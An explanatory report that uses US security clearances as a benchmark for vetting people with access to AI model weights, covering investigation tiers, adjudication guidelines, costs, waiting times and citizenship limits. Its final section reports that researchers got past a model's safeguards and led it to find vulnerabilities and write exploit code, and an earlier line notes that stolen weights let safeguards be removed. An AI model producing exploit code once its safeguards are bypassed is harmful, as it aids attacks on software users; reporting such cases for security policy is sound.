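# Security clearances as a benchmark for vetting people with access to AI model weights

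## What is a security clearance, and why measure the vetting of AI researchers against it?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The United States has three levels, based on the harm a leak could do to national security: damage (Confidential), serious damage (Secret) and exceptionally grave damage (Top Secret). The government first collects records and interviews about the person's life (the background investigation). An official then weighs the results and grants or refuses the clearance (the adjudication). Millions of Americans have gone through this procedure, including soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors, and no other check this thorough has covered so many people.

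Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem of trust. They need to protect a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. The research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on the weights because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and pay only to run the finished model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

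Vetting does not apply to weights that developers publish for anyone to download. Restricted weights go only to approved people, mostly the developer's own staff and contractors, though some developers also send copies to outside researchers who apply. Any of these people could misuse their access, and in that sense each is an insider. RAND found that by 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recalled. It pointed to Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had offered to researchers on application in early 2023, and to a model from the French company Mistral.

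Checks on people who want restricted weights vary widely. In the lightest, the host confirms that the applicant controls an email address and has accepted a licence. A university address adds a little assurance, since it implies that an institution has taken the person on. A stricter host reads a research proposal or telephones the applicant's department. Employers usually go further and confirm identity, past jobs and criminal record. Government investigators do the most thorough checks, which include pulling credit files and talking to neighbours.

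### The clearance as an upper bound

The clearance system is useful as an upper bound on what vetting can achieve. If the heaviest vetting anyone applies at scale still lets some leakers through, we should not expect lighter vetting of the same people to do better.

If N people apply for access, a share p of them would leak, and vetting turns away a share d of those would-be leakers, then N × p × (1 − d) would-be leakers get access. For example, if 1 per cent of 1,000 applicants would leak, vetting that stops half of the would-be leakers lets five through, and vetting that stops none lets all ten through. These figures are only illustrative; nobody knows the true ones. A clearance investigator's d should be an upper bound on the d of a host who confirms a university address, because the host has only a small part of the facts that the investigator has.

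The bound does not fix p or N. AI researchers may be more or less inclined to leak than soldiers or intelligence analysts, and a laboratory that gives twenty people access may go decades without a leak even if it vets them badly. The bound is also an expectation rather than a theorem, because a laboratory could learn more by questioning candidates closely about their views on open release, which a clearance investigator has no particular reason to ask about.

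The bound applies only to vetting, and a developer can also make the weights hard for anyone to copy. RAND recommends measures such as software interfaces that let staff use the weights without extracting them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system. The files of leading models run to terabytes, so capping transfer speed is more practical for them than for a one-page document. Some of the roughly thirty experts RAND consulted thought that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

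RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, each based on the attackers that a system should be able to stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professional hackers who pick targets of opportunity. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 is for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Insiders first appear at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND requires an insider-threat programme at SL3 and a more advanced one, with occasional integrity tests of employees, at SL4. The clearance system is already part of this proposed standard, because the requirements for SL5, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024, include protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret material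 in its most closely held compartments.

### One applicant, from job offer to decision

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides American vetting into as many as six steps. An engineer whose new job with a defence contractor requires Top Secret access will go through all six.

A government agency, or a contractor approved for classified work, must start the process by sponsoring her. With few exceptions, she must also be a US citizen. Her employer makes a conditional offer, and its security office sends her the paperwork.

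The main document is Standard Form 86, or SF-86, the questionnaire for national security positions. The applicant lists her addresses and jobs for the past ten years, her relatives, people who know her well, her foreign contacts and travel, and any arrests, drug use, serious debts or past security violations. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime. The government is replacing the SF-86 and two related forms, which it has used for more than thirty years, with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The change has barely begun. According to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform, collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026 and plans to use them for all vetting by September 2027.

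She then provides fingerprints, which are used to confirm her identity and search criminal records. The investigation cannot begin without them. Her sponsor does an initial check of credit, citizenship and law-enforcement databases, and may let her start work based on a preliminary determination while the investigation continues.

An investigator then takes over, most likely from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95 per cent of federal background investigations. The investigator compares her answers with official records and interviews her, asking further about anything that looks inconsistent or incomplete. The investigator also visits or calls her references, supervisors, colleagues and neighbours, and looks for acquaintances she did not name, because people choose referees who like them. The investigator then reports the findings without judging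 whether she should get a clearance.

The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* allow an adjudicator to decide whether to grant the clearance only after the investigation is complete. The standards come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets clearance policy across the government. Some agencies add other conditions, such as a polygraph or a psychological examination. If the adjudicator grants the clearance, the agency enrols the engineer in continuous vetting, a set of automated record checks that run for as long as she holds the position. If the adjudicator denies it, the engineer can usually appeal.

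### How an adjudicator decides

Every agency applies the same criteria, ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which officials know as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 or SEAD 4. There are thirteen guidelines:

- A: allegiance to the United States
- B: foreign influence
- C: foreign preference
- D: sexual behaviour
- E: personal conduct
- F: financial considerations
- G: alcohol consumption
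- H: drug involvement and substance misuse
- I: psychological conditions
- J: criminal conduct
- K: handling protected information
- L: outside activities
- M: use of information technology

For each guideline, ODNI describes a concern, conditions that may disqualify a person, and conditions that may ease the concern. Suppose the engineer shares a flat with a partner who has close ties to a foreign government. Under Guideline B, this living arrangement counts against her if it creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure or inducement, whatever the partner's citizenship. The adjudicator may also find, in her favour, that her relationships and loyalties in the United States are so deep that she would resolve any conflict in favour of the US. The guidelines have no points system for deciding the case.

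Under the whole-person concept, the adjudicator must weigh all reliable information, favourable and unfavourable, past and present, and reach what ODNI calls an overall common-sense judgment. ODNI lists nine factors to consider about any troubling conduct, including its seriousness, how recent it was, the person's age at the time, the motive, and how likely it is to recur. A single grave problem can be enough for a refusal, as can several small ones that form a pattern of poor judgment. Any remaining doubt goes against the applicant. An adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning about future incidents, or recommend an exception where the agency can manage a specific risk.

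### Secret and Top Secret investigations

Officials apply the same thirteen guidelines to Secret and Top Secret clearances but rely on very different amounts of evidence. A Secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation and a Top Secret clearance requires a Tier 5 investigation, under a five-tier scheme that also covers positions without access to classified information.

| | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|
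| Access | Confidential and Secret | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence |
| Records | Federal databases, police records, credit report | The same, plus civil court records and checks on a spouse or partner |
| Interview with the applicant | Only if the file raises an issue | Always |
| Interviews with other people | Only if the file raises an issue | Employers, neighbours, references, former spouses |
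| Successor | Moderate Tier | High Tier |

A person with a clean file can therefore get a Secret clearance without speaking to an investigator. Tier 5 is the right benchmark for vetting people with access to model weights because it is the more thorough of the two investigations and is the basis for the Top Secret standard in RAND's SL5.

The names in the bottom row come from a reform that will reduce the five tiers to three. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Moderate Tier will cover Secret access and the High Tier Top Secret. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the Performance Accountability Council expects the others to follow by the end of September 2027. Most of what is known so far about how cleared people behave comes from people vetted under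 the older tiers.

### Need to know

A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. Walsh and colleagues list three conditions for access: an adjudicator has found the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the specific information, meaning that their work requires it. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies one country's navy has no right to read Top Secret reports on another country's missiles.

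The most sensitive intelligence is further divided into compartments. Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, is a designation that gives a Top Secret holder access to particular compartments, one at a time. It is often mistaken for a level above Top Secret.

Need to know limits access and does not depend on a person's character, so it falls outside the upper bound on vetting. It also transfers easily to AI, because many of a developer's employees need to use a model but far fewer need to read its weights. RAND likewise observes that most uses of frontier models do not require flexible access to the full weights file.

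### How many people hold clearances

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), the last full official count, reports that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access. The rest were eligible in case their work came to require access, as many members of the armed forces are.

| 1 October 2019 | Eligible | With access |
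|---|---|---|
| Confidential or Secret | 2,859,877 | 1,697,798 |
| Top Secret | 1,384,060 | 1,251,958 |
| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 |

Nearly half a million of the people eligible for access to Top Secret information worked for contractors, so the government already has experience investigating private-sector staff on a large scale.

ODNI had published no later count by August 2022, according to *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Newer official data cover only part of the government. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) include a chart covering the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, up to mid-2026. The chart omits four of the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency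 (NSA), and includes people who have left their posts but remain eligible. It has no printed totals, but ClearanceJobs put its total at roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and the number with access at between 2.2 and 2.4 million over the past several years.

The smaller figure, which counts only people with access, is the better starting point for estimating how often cleared people leak, because someone who is eligible but has no access cannot leak anything new. Both figures deserve some caution. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had supplied to ODNI for the spring of 2024, including figures on how many people held clearances, and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete.

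### How many people are refused

There is no single refusal rate for security clearances, and the published rates vary widely. In *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article for the job board ClearedJobs.Net, Jones reports that the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 of them, or 0.22 per cent, as denied or revoked. The 1,810 cases cover both new applicants and people who lost a clearance they already had, and the 836,461 include decisions on ordinary employment and building passes.

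Some intelligence agencies have reported much higher rates. In figures from six years earlier, Jones found 8.5 per cent for the Central Intelligence Agency and 0.0 per cent for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Security Magazine's *Federal Security Clearances Drop 9 Percent Since 2011* reports that the NSA rejected 7.2 per cent of applicants in fiscal year 2013 and 5.7 per cent the year before. Later figures are harder to find. ODNI blacked out the intelligence agencies' percentages in the public copy of its report for 2019.

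These rates don't measure how well vetting works. A rate near zero may mean that adjudicators approve applicants with little scrutiny. It may also mean that employers sponsor only candidates who are likely to pass, and that people with something to hide never apply or drop out when they see the form. A high rate is also ambiguous, since an agency can refuse many harmless people. We would need to know how many of the people refused would have leaked to calculate the share of would-be leakers the process stops (d in the earlier arithmetic). Nobody can observe that, because those people never got access.

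### What an investigator can and cannot see

Investigators are good at finding past events that left a trace. Debts appear in credit files and arrests in police records. Investigators learn about foreign relatives, business interests and travel from the questionnaire, official databases and interviews. A former supervisor may remember that the applicant broke security rules.

Investigators also catch lies, which may be the most productive part of their work. ODNI acknowledges in the guidelines that the process depends on applicants to provide relevant information about themselves, and it treats deliberate falsification as a serious concern in its own right. In its review of denials in 2025, ClearanceJobs found that those involving drugs were usually because applicants had failed to disclose past use or said they would keep using drugs because their state allowed it. An applicant who had used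 drugs, disclosed it and stopped was in a better position than one who hid it.

An investigator cannot find motives that do not yet exist, such as the grievance an employee will develop after three years in the job or the debt that will make a bribe attractive. Adjudicators do predict whether past misconduct is likely to recur, but they need some misconduct to work from. A 24-year-old with good grades, no debts and no arrests gives them almost nothing to extrapolate from, and many AI researchers fit that description.

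Beliefs that a person has never acted on or voiced are just as hard to detect. ODNI acknowledges that "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators," such as support for sabotage or association with people who plan violence against the government. Someone who privately thinks the public has a right to see certain secrets will show none of these indicators. Vetting may miss even more when the secrets are model weights, because the guidelines concern loyalty to the United States and the protection of its secrets. A researcher who believes that powerful AI models should belong to everyone could be a loyal citizen, pass on all thirteen guidelines, and still regard publishing the weights as a public service.

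## What does a clearance investigation cost, and how long does it take?

A Tier 5 investigation costs about thirteen times as much as a Tier 3 one, mainly because investigators have to go out and interview people. DCSA (2025) set its prices for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, in a notice to the agencies that buy its services, and kept investigation prices the same as in fiscal 2026. Agencies in the Department of War pay more than others because DCSA also adjudicates their cases.

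| Fiscal 2027 price | Other agencies | Department of War, with adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | $455 | $735 |
| Tier 5 | $5,890 | $6,240 |
| Tier 5, priority service | $6,361 | $6,739 |
| Continuous vetting, per person per year | $83.40 | $94.80 |

DCSA charges an extra 8 per cent to move a Tier 5 case ahead of standard ones, and does not offer this priority service for Tier 3. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists continuous vetting at $80.40 and $91.80 a year for fiscal 2026, but the price is now slightly higher because the subscription includes more checks.

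Continuous vetting costs much less than the periodic reinvestigations it replaced. Agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. A Tier 5 reinvestigation costs the Department of War $3,580, while five years of continuous vetting cost $474. DCSA stopped selling reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

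### Where the money goes

DCSA also sells parts of an investigation separately, and these prices help explain the gap between the tiers. A credit check costs $12 and an FBI fingerprint check costs $10. A full interview with the applicant costs $1,139, and an interview with someone who knows the applicant costs $424. One applicant interview and ten interviews with acquaintances, a plausible number, would cost $5,379, most of the price of a Tier 5 investigation.

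Some cases cost more than the list price. If an issue in a Tier 3 file calls for an interview, DCSA adds $1,056, which more than triples the bill. Enquiries abroad add $990 to any investigation, so a Tier 5 investigation of an engineer who has lived overseas could cost $6,880 before adjudication. An agency that wants a search of the applicant's public online posts pays another $280. Under the new three-tier system, DCSA will average most of the unplanned extras into flat prices, initially $845 for the Moderate Tier and $6,000 for the High Tier.

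Prices have changed little in nine years. A Tier 5 investigation cost $5,596 in fiscal 2018, and the current price is only 5 per cent higher, without adjusting for inflation. The price fell to $4,435 in fiscal 2024, although investigations had not become cheaper to do. DCSA's *Agency publishes Federal Investigations Notice (FIN)* (2023) attributes this to a one-time cut of 18 per cent to return surplus cash to customers. DCSA raised prices by 10 per cent in fiscal 2026 and expected to do so again in fiscal 2027, but says improvements to its procedures made the second increase unnecessary.

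Developed Vetting, Britain's nearest equivalent to a Tier 5 investigation, also takes a lot of staff time. UK Security Vetting, the unit that handles most of the British government's checks, searches criminal, credit and security records and reviews the applicant's finances. A vetting officer then interviews the applicant at length and may interview people who know them. As in the United States, applicants need a sponsor and cannot buy the check themselves.

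### Who pays

DCSA bills the agency that orders the investigation. Before placing an order, the agency must sign an interagency agreement with DCSA and commit the money. A private company cannot sign one, so an AI developer cannot order a Tier 5 investigation at the list price. For the same reason, the government pays for the investigations of contractors' employees. The contractor still pays its own security staff, and it pays new employees who cannot yet do the classified work they were hired for.

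Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told a House committee in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* that the agency conducted 142,800 Top Secret and 426,400 Secret investigations in fiscal 2025. At current list prices, without adjudication or extras, the Top Secret investigations would cost about $841 million and the Secret ones about $194 million. Top Secret cases are therefore a quarter of the clearance investigations but about four-fifths of the cost. DCSA also carried out 423,300 suitability investigations, which are for federal jobs rather than clearances, and about 1.6 million quick checks of criminal history.

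### Why the published times disagree

Official figures available in mid-2026 for how long Top Secret vetting takes differ widely, mostly because officials count different things. The Performance Accountability Council reported that high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, took 60 days in April to June 2026, down from 157 in the summer of 2025. DCSA told contractors at a meeting of a joint government and industry committee that a Top Secret clearance took 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs.

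| What the figure covers | Days |
|---|---|
| High-risk investigations, fastest 90 per cent, from the council's supplemental metrics | 60 |
| The same measure, from the council's main report | 67 |
| All high-risk investigations | 82 |
| All Top Secret investigations of contractors' employees | 97 |
| The same, plus 20 days of initiation and 126 of adjudication | 243 |

Congress established the "fastest 90 per cent" convention in 2004, under which officials drop the slowest tenth of cases and average the rest. If nine cases take 60 days each and one takes 300, the reported average is 60 days, although the true average is 84. In its report for April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council switched to counting all cases, which raised the average for high-risk investigations from 67 days to 82.

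The 60-day and 67-day figures probably differ because they cover different periods. There was a similar gap for the previous quarter. The Performance Accountability Council reported that Top Secret investigations took 57 days "by the end of the quarter", but its next report gave 90 days for high-risk investigations in the same quarter. Investigations were getting faster, so an average over the whole quarter would be higher than one for its final weeks.

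Contractors' employees wait 97 days, compared with 82 days for the high-risk group as a whole. That group also includes federal employees, members of the armed forces and some people whose jobs involve no classified information. DCSA may be slower with contractors, or their cases may be harder.

Adding the other phases makes by far the largest difference. Contractors' employees wait 126 days for adjudication, longer than for the investigation. The same is true of Secret clearances, which take 21 days for initiation, 59 for investigation and 117 for adjudication, or 197 in all. Adjudication adds only $350 to the Department of War's price for a Tier 5 case, about 6 per cent of the total, yet it takes up half the wait. This suggests that most files spend those four months in a queue.

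Investigation is no longer the slowest phase for contractors, but a year earlier it was the slowest across the government by a wide margin. In July to September 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council, high-risk cases took 12 days to initiate, 168 to investigate and 40 to adjudicate, or 220 in all. These figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases and cover federal employees as well as contractors, so we cannot compare them directly with the 243 days.

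End-to-end times across the government have fallen since then. The Performance Accountability Council reports that high-risk cases took 148 days in January to March 2026, against a goal of 75, and it projected 146 days for the following quarter. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, took 85 days against a goal of 40. For the staff of a private company, the 243-day figure is the better guide because it covers contractors, includes the slow cases and runs from application to decision.

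### How reliable the figures are

Some of the older figures are wrong. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from spring 2024 and found 36 of them inaccurate. The seven agencies that supplied them were not a random sample, but one of them, DCSA, had made an error that affected 95 per cent of the clearances completed across the government.

The error accounted for 30 of the 36 inaccurate statistics. ODNI's guidance was to rank cases by end-to-end time, drop the slowest tenth, and average every phase over the remaining cases. DCSA instead dropped the slowest tenth separately for each phase. A case with a very slow adjudication but a fast investigation might therefore count towards the investigation average but not the adjudication average. Removing the slowest cases from each phase made every average too low.

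For example, ODNI calculated that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, took 28 days on average to initiate a case, when the correct figure was 36. ODNI also wrongly reported that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractors. Nearly half of the statistics affected by the error were off by 20 per cent or more.

DCSA used the faulty method from fiscal 2020 and corrected it from the start of fiscal 2025, so the error does not explain the fall in waiting times since mid-2025. Comparisons with 2020 to 2024 are less reliable, because cases in those years took longer than officials reported.

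GAO also found that the official count started too late. ODNI counted initiation from the day an applicant submitted the form, which left out the 3 to 10 days people usually need to fill it in and the 2 to 5 days some need to correct mistakes. Up to 15 days could go uncounted. ODNI has written a new definition that includes this time and planned to apply it from fiscal 2026.

### The inventory since 2018

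The number of open investigations has a strong influence on how long each one takes.

| Date | Open investigations |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | 725,000 |
| 2019 | about 303,000 |
| September 2024 | just over 290,000 |
| January 2026 | about 98,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 121,000 or over 152,000 |

We can roughly estimate the average time per case by dividing the number of open cases by the number DCSA completes each day. In fiscal 2025, DCSA handled about 992,500 Secret, Top Secret and suitability investigations, or roughly 2,700 a day. At that pace, an investigation takes about 107 days on average with 290,000 cases open, and about 37 days with 100,000 open. These averages include both quick and slow cases, and Top Secret investigations take longer than average.

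The inventory peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, a month after the government began its Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform. The first phase focused on reducing the backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). By 2019 the inventory had fallen by more than half, to the 303,000 that Security Magazine reported, and officials hoped to reach 200,000 by the end of that year. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Digital Team Launches Bid to Fix Clearance Backlog*, Garry Reid, a senior Pentagon security official, credited the decline to automated record checks and continuous evaluation, the earlier form of continuous vetting.

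By September 2024 the inventory had risen back above 290,000, and waiting times for Top Secret clearances also grew between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Overbaugh, who took over DCSA in November 2025 after the department dismissed its leaders, told Congress that the agency had taken on new missions at the expense of its main job, though he did not tie this to the inventory in particular.

The inventory then fell by about 65 per cent between the start of 2025 and January 2026, to the lowest level DCSA has recorded. The Performance Accountability Council credits reforms that made DCSA more efficient. Investigations sped up soon afterwards, and by the end of March 2026 DCSA was completing Secret and Top Secret investigations at a pace not approached since 2012.

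In the spring of 2026 the inventory rose again, from 98,000 to 152,000, although DCSA had expected it to stay near 100,000 and fall below that level by the end of September. The Performance Accountability Council gives two causes. Continuous vetting produced more alerts that investigators had to follow up, and open cases of this kind rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The armed forces and other agencies also requested more investigations, partly for seasonal hiring and for staff moving into more sensitive positions. The alerts explain about a third of the increase, so new demand probably explains most of the rest.

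The council's main report gives only 121,000 open cases for the same quarter. The two figures would nearly match if only the larger one includes the 27,000 follow-up cases. The council expects the growing number of open cases to slow investigations, so they may take longer than they did in mid-2026.

### A computer system eight years late

DCSA still does much of this work on old computer systems. In 2015, two security breaches at the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations, exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. The next year, the Defense Department began work on a replacement for the old systems, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which it planned to finish in 2019.

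*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO's testimony to the same House committee, describes the delays. DCSA took over the project in 2020, missed its new deadlines and paused the work in early 2024 to make another plan. By the end of fiscal 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion, about $1.1 billion of it on developing NBIS and about $1.3 billion on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, and now plans to complete the system by the end of fiscal 2027 and retire the old equipment in fiscal 2028.

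GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The programme has not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and has not analysed the risks to its dates. NBIS officials replied that they build the software in small steps and that a fixed chain of tasks would misrepresent their work. Their record gives some support to GAO's view, since between April 2025 and January 2026 the government postponed at least 46 per cent of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS.

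This spending makes vetting more expensive than DCSA's listed prices. The $2.2 billion is about $314 million a year, or a little over $300 for each of the roughly one million investigations DCSA does annually. That figure overstates what NBIS adds to the cost of an investigation, because the system will also run continuous vetting and some of the money may already be included in DCSA's prices.

Investigation times fell by more than half in 2025 and 2026 while NBIS was still unfinished, so the system cannot be the only reason that clearances are slow. NBIS should speed up adjudication the most. The Performance Accountability Council expects it to decide simple cases automatically and leave adjudicators more time for difficult ones.

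### Automation and AI

Part of this automation already exists. A service called eVetting applies fixed rules to files with no problems or only minor ones, and approves them without a human adjudicator. The Performance Accountability Council counted more than 102,000 such favourable decisions in 2025 and estimated that they saved 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. By mid-2026, 39 of the 68 agencies the Council hopes to sign up were using the service. The rules cover Tier 3 and a lower tier for public trust positions, so eVetting speeds up Secret clearances more than Top Secret ones.

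DCSA has also begun to use AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who said the agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. The cut from months to hours can only apply to parts of the process, because whole clearances still took months in mid-2026. Software can compare a form with a database in seconds, but in a Tier 5 case an investigator still has to find a former neighbour and talk to them. DCSA plans to hold some interviews by video, which would save travel.

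### Starting work before the investigation ends

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers who go through vetting start work on a preliminary determination, before the final decision. DCSA does not charge for the quick record checks used to make that determination.

The 80 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Agencies report these decisions by hand, only about half responded in the most recent round, and the council can do little to audit what they send. The figure also covers everyone who goes through vetting, including people in low-risk jobs, so the share among future Top Secret holders could be quite different.

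Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 favourable preliminary determinations in 2025, and the Performance Accountability Council estimates that each saved 132 days on average. In April to June 2026, a preliminary determination took about 24 days for a high-risk position and 11 for a moderate-risk one.

A person who starts work this way cannot automatically see classified information, and an agency can keep new employees away from sensitive files until the investigation is complete. An interim clearance lets the holder use classified material in the meantime. Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA was expanding interim clearances at the Secret level, with automated rules to decide who qualifies.

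For a high-risk position, the preliminary determination comes at 24 days and the final decision at 146, about four months later. During that time, investigators may not yet have interviewed the new employee's former colleagues or neighbours, and those interviews account for most of the price of a Tier 5 investigation. An AI developer with similar waiting times would have to either keep a new researcher away from the weights for months or give access based on record checks. If it gave early access, its vetting during those months would be closer to Tier 3 than to Tier 5.

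## Who can get a clearance, and who in AI research cannot?

Many AI researchers have no legal way to apply for a clearance. An applicant needs a sponsor, a job that involves classified information and, normally, US citizenship. A private employer also needs its own approval, called a facility clearance. The rules for companies are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which the government publishes in the eCFR, its online edition of federal regulations.

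### No classified work, no clearance

Under the manual, a contractor may request a clearance for an employee only if that person needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. The contractor must keep such requests to a minimum and may not build a "cache of cleared employees". It can start the process before a new employee arrives only if the person has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance.

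A commercial developer's weights are normally unclassified, however valuable they are. Suppose forty engineers at a developer can copy the weights of its best model, and five of them also need classified information for a government contract. The developer can request clearances for those five but not for the other thirty-five, because handling the weights does not require classified information.

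Even for the five, the developer would learn little from the process. The government tells a contractor whether it has granted or refused a clearance. The company's security officer may read an employee's SF-86 to check that it is complete, but the company may not use the answers for anything else, such as deciding who should handle the weights.

### Sponsors and facility clearances

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it on the ground that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. It can sponsor a company that is still bidding for the work. The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme for companies that protect critical infrastructure, but it also exists to give people access to classified information.

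The company must be organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme need clearances, and with rare exceptions they must be US citizens. Other executives and majority owners must either get clearances or accept a formal resolution that bars them from classified information.

Officials also look for foreign ownership, control or influence, including minority stakes and any power a foreign government has over board appointments. If a foreign interest could steer the company in a way that exposes classified information, the company must agree to measures that remove or reduce the risk. A developer that has raised a lot of money abroad could find this the hardest condition to meet.

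Under clearance rules, an independent researcher could not get a copy of restricted weights. Contractors may request clearances only for their own employees and consultants, so a host could not request one for an outside applicant. Hiring the researcher as a consultant would help only if the work was classified. Even then, the researcher could use classified material only on the contractor's premises or on authorised visits, and could not take a copy to work on elsewhere.

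Researchers abroad are no better off, and those with a clearance from their own government cannot simply show it to an American company. For NATO contracts, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the NATO body that placed the contract must first confirm that the work requires a clearance, and the two governments then verify the foreign employee's clearance between themselves.

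### Citizenship and the Limited Access Authorization

ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that Executive Order 12968 restricts clearances to US citizens. This includes naturalised citizens, who can prove their citizenship with a certificate of naturalisation, but excludes permanent residents, however long they have lived in the country.

A non-citizen's only alternative to a clearance is a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA does not regard as a clearance. The government grants one in rare cases, when the person has an unusual skill urgently needed for a specific government contract and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available.

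| | Clearance | Limited Access Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level | Top Secret | Secret |
| Investigation for Secret access | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
| Scope | Whatever the person's work requires | One programme or project |
| Temporary access during the investigation | Possible | Not allowed |
| Intelligence information | Possible with further approval | Not allowed |

Before the investigation begins, the contractor needs either an export licence from the State Department or a written decision that the government may disclose the information to the applicant. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application. DCSA also requires an approved technology control plan, which sets out who may have access to controlled technology and on what conditions. Applicants who have lived outside the United States in the past ten years may have to complete separate security forms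 for those countries.

This exception authorises access only up to Secret, which is below the Top Secret standard in RAND's SL5. A leading AI researcher with a rare skill may seem to fit the exception, but could not use it to meet that standard. A developer that applied the Top Secret personnel rules to its weights would have to exclude every non-citizen.

### How much of the AI workforce this excludes

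The citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the AI workforce, although nobody has published the exact share. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that as of July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal analysis from July 2026, cites that estimate and newer figures from the think tank MacroPolo. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 per cent earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions.

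These figures do not measure citizenship. CSET's 70 per cent includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have since become citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance because of their nationality must be below 70 per cent, possibly well below.

Developers know the real numbers but have not made them public. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine AI companies to ask how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them can access model weights, and which roles are closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

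Researchers who become US citizens can still have difficulty getting a clearance. Relatives abroad can raise concerns under Guideline B, and an investigator will struggle to find and interview someone's former neighbours in Beijing or Moscow. Nearly everything known about how cleared people behave comes from US citizens, most of whom investigators could check within the United States. Investigators would probably learn less from the same checks on a researcher who grew up in China, so the upper limit that clearances suggest for how well vetting can work is likely to be lower for such applicants.

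### The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government restricted access to two AI models by nationality. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, as versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

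On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, which in export law broadly means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

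The order could apply to people inside the country because of a long-standing rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to India. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

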